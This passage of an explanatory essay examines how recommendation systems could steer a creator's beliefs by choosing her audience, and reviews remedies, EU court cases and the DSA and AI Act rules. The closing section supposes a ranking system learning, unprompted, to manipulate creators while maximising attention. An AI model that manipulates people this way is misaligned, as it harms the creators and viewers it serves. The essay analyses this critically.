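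among her viewers: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

among all users: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%

Pollsters make similar corrections when their samples contain too many people of one kind. The 27% would still be too high if the ranking system had also picked the remaining viewers because they were likely to enjoy the video.

The memory experiment in Cologne is still the closest evidence that disclosure might help. Disclosure would do less for a creator who simply enjoys the praise. She might even use the dashboard to learn which viewers to please, and make her videos more alarming.

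Disclosure also reduces viewers' privacy. Suppose the dashboard shows that 14 of Ines's 20 viewers agreed with a video. Her sister texts that she has just watched it, and the figure changes to 15 of 21. Ines now knows that the platform has classed her sister as agreeing. Platforms could largely prevent this by rounding the figures and showing them only for large audiences, but then the smallest creators, whose audiences are the easiest to slant, would get no information.

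### Asking people the algorithm didn't pick

A platform could also show each video to some randomly chosen users, ask all of them for their opinion, and report the answers separately. It would have to ask everyone because people who comment unprompted are unusual even in a random audience. Twenty answers per video would be too few to learn much from, but over 20 videos Ines would have 400, enough to estimate approval to within about 5 percentage points. If one person in ten answered, the platform would need to show each video to 200 people, many of whom have no interest in food.

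If Ines treats approval as evidence of what is true, she can read the 400 answers from random viewers and ignore 100,000 likes. If approval works as a reward, the likes influence her too. Suppose 60% of the public approves of her calm videos, but only 20% of the audience the platform has chosen does. In the earlier learning model, she keeps her view only if at least three quarters of the feedback she responds to comes from the random viewers. A small box on her dashboard showing their answers is unlikely to influence her that much.

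Even feedback from a random sample of users would push Ines away from her moderate view if only 30% of all users shared it. A platform that wanted to steer her could also rig the sample, so an outsider would need to check that it was chosen at random.

*Creator-friendly Algorithms* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes design workshops in which 12 YouTube creators, recruited in South Korea, asked for other changes. A classical musician who also wrote songs wanted to tell the algorithm which of the two he was doing. Others wanted YouTube to promote a creator's experiments in a separate section, to judge videos on effort as well as views, and to let creators compare their figures with those of channels of a similar size. One proposed a "test board" that would predict how a video would do before its creator uploaded it.

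Some of these ideas could make creators harder to steer. If YouTube guaranteed viewers for experiments, a creator could try a new subject without losing her whole audience. But the test board could make creators easier to steer. If it predicted that Ines's calm video would flop, she might never post it, and the prediction would never be tested on real viewers.

Choi and colleagues also propose their own idea, "beta-viewers" who would watch a new creator's videos before publication and offer criticism and encouragement. If the platform chose them at random, they would provide much the same protection as a random sample, and Ines would hear from them before the crowd. Choi and colleagues suggest that software could simulate such an audience, but then she would again be relying on a model's prediction. Nobody has yet shown that any of the designs from the workshops changes what creators post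 or believe.

### What creators can do for themselves

Creators can act without waiting for platforms to change. The management researchers Pillemer, Roberts, Harrison and Murphy studied what they call audience entanglement, in which creators become so psychologically tied to their followers that the audience affects what they make, what their work means to them and how they see themselves. *The creator economy is headed for $500 billion* (Pillemer, 2026) describes interviews with 54 visual artists and musicians with very large followings.

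Many creators felt trapped. An illustrator with millions of followers said he would rather die than make more of the relatable comics that had made him successful. Another found harsh criticism easier to cope with than fans telling her that her art was getting them through a bereavement or a divorce.

The illustrator's case shows that people do not always come to like what they get rewarded for. His audience had shaped his work for years, but he hated the result. His strategic adaptation did not turn into internalisation, at least in his taste for comics.

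NYU Stern's *When Your Audience Becomes Your Boss* lists three ways creators coped. They distanced themselves from audience input by limiting when and how they used the platform. They depersonalised criticism, treating it as neutral or even useful information. They also worked out their own standards so they could judge their work by their own goals instead of by approval.

These habits would address different causes of drift. Distance reduces both the reward and the misleading evidence. Personal standards should help most against value capture, because they give a creator something to aim for besides the number. For instance, before Ines posts a video, she could check every claim in it against a source, and count the video as a success if the sources support them. Neither habit would do much about arguments she has already talked herself into.

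The research concerned wellbeing and creative freedom, not belief. It relied on interviews, which can show which tactics creators found helpful but not whether those tactics caused the improvement. Creators may have found it easier to put their phones down because they already felt better. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of political commentators to hide their metrics for three months, and survey the whole group privately before and after. The drawback is that the commentators who hid their metrics would also miss corrections from viewers who knew more than they did.

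### Must a platform explain why fewer people saw a post?

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users clear and specific reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible, stop it from earning money or suspend an account. The duty applies only when the platform acts because it thinks the content is illegal or breaks its terms.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal scholar and privacy activist, used this rule against X. In October 2023, he posted a news report that criticised an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software wrongly flagged the post as possible abuse material and restricted his whole account. His posts disappeared from search results and from the feeds of people who didn't follow him. He learned of the restriction only because other users told him, and X's lawyers didn't explain it until January 2024.

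The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had broken both Article 17 and its contract with Mekić, who paid for a premium account. X argued that he could still use the main features, and that its terms allowed it to withdraw any of them. The court found those terms unfair. Mekić had asked for only $1.87 in damages, his subscription fee for the period (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*). The Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche used data protection law to win about €27,000 from Meta over hidden restrictions.

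Article 17 would rarely apply when a platform steers creators by choosing who sees their work. If X's model predicts that few people will like Ines's calm video and X shows it to fewer of them, X owes her no reasons because it hasn't accused her of breaking a rule. If X shows the video to the usual number of people but picks hostile ones, it hasn't even made the video less visible. Leerssen adds that users can prove they are missing from search results by searching for themselves, but it is much harder to prove that a recommendation system has demoted them.

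Giving reasons also has a drawback. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that platforms would have to explain themselves to trolls, and could no longer secretly hide trolls' posts from everyone else. Leerssen has raised similar concerns about spammers and criminals, but considers them mostly theoretical for now because platforms often fail to give reasons. Article 17 also exempts deceptive bulk commercial content.

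Mekić won a second case, under the EU's data protection law, to see what X had recorded about him. On 14 April 2026, an appeal court ordered X to hand over nearly all of its internal moderation notes on his account or pay €4,000 a day, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). X said disclosure would help people evade its systems, but ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the judges read the notes and mostly disagreed. They did let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bots could use them to learn how fast its defences respond.

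In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* ("Answers to parliamentary questions about the court ruling"), the Dutch state secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen (2026), confirmed that the order took effect at once and described it as an application of existing law to one case. The same right could still help other creators. If a platform gave Ines a score for how strongly she responds to likes, as LinkedIn once estimated for its members, that score would probably count as her personal data, but her viewers' names and opinions would not, because those are other people's data.

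### Disclosing how the ranking works

Article 27 of the same law covers ordinary ranking. Platforms must state in their terms, in plain language, the main criteria that decide what they recommend and why some count for more than others. If users can choose between several ways of ranking, the platform must let them switch easily at any time.

A platform that deliberately ranked posts by their political stance would have to disclose this if stance was one of its main criteria. But "we show people posts they are likely to react to" would be a true description of a system that found Ines an alarmed audience, and she couldn't learn from it who saw the cereal video. More detail would help researchers, but it would also help people game the system. Anyone who knows that X counts copying a link as about 28 likes can ask their fans to copy it.

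Dutch courts have enforced the right to choose a feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Meta had broken the law because Facebook and Instagram didn't keep users on a chronological feed after they chose it (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, Meta had by then stopped disputing the violation, and most Dutch users could choose a feed of posts from accounts they follow.

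This right belongs to readers, so Ines can't choose the chronological feed for her followers. If many of them chose it, the platform would have less control over who saw her posts. The law gives her no equivalent right to have her posts distributed without profiling.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create. In November 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had failed to do this for its For You feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the case concerns viewers who get one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. Although the case has so far been about viewers, the Commission could apply the same reasoning to a feed's effects on political commentators, since harm to civic discourse is one of the listed risks. It could then address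 how feeds choose a creator's audience, even if the creator hasn't noticed it happening.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning steering. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Companies that break this rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

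The ban applies only if the technique noticeably weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Secretly filling Ines's audience with people who fear additives could well count as manipulative. Her decision to make fifty alarming videos might count as one she wouldn't otherwise have made, but a change in her beliefs alone wouldn't be enough.

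Harm would be harder to prove. If Ines told viewers to stop taking a medicine and some became seriously ill, the ban could apply, because it also covers harm to people other than the person manipulated. It almost certainly wouldn't apply if she only persuaded them to stop eating breakfast cereal. A platform that turned a thousand commentators against a tax might change an election without causing harm that a court would recognise under the ban.

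The ban can apply even if the company didn't want to change anyone's behaviour, because it covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. But if a ranking system arrived at the technique by itself while learning to hold viewers' attention, lawyers could argue over whether the technique was "purposefully" manipulative. Regulators would also have to show that the choice of audience led to Ines's decision, and the best evidence would come from an experiment that only the platform can run.
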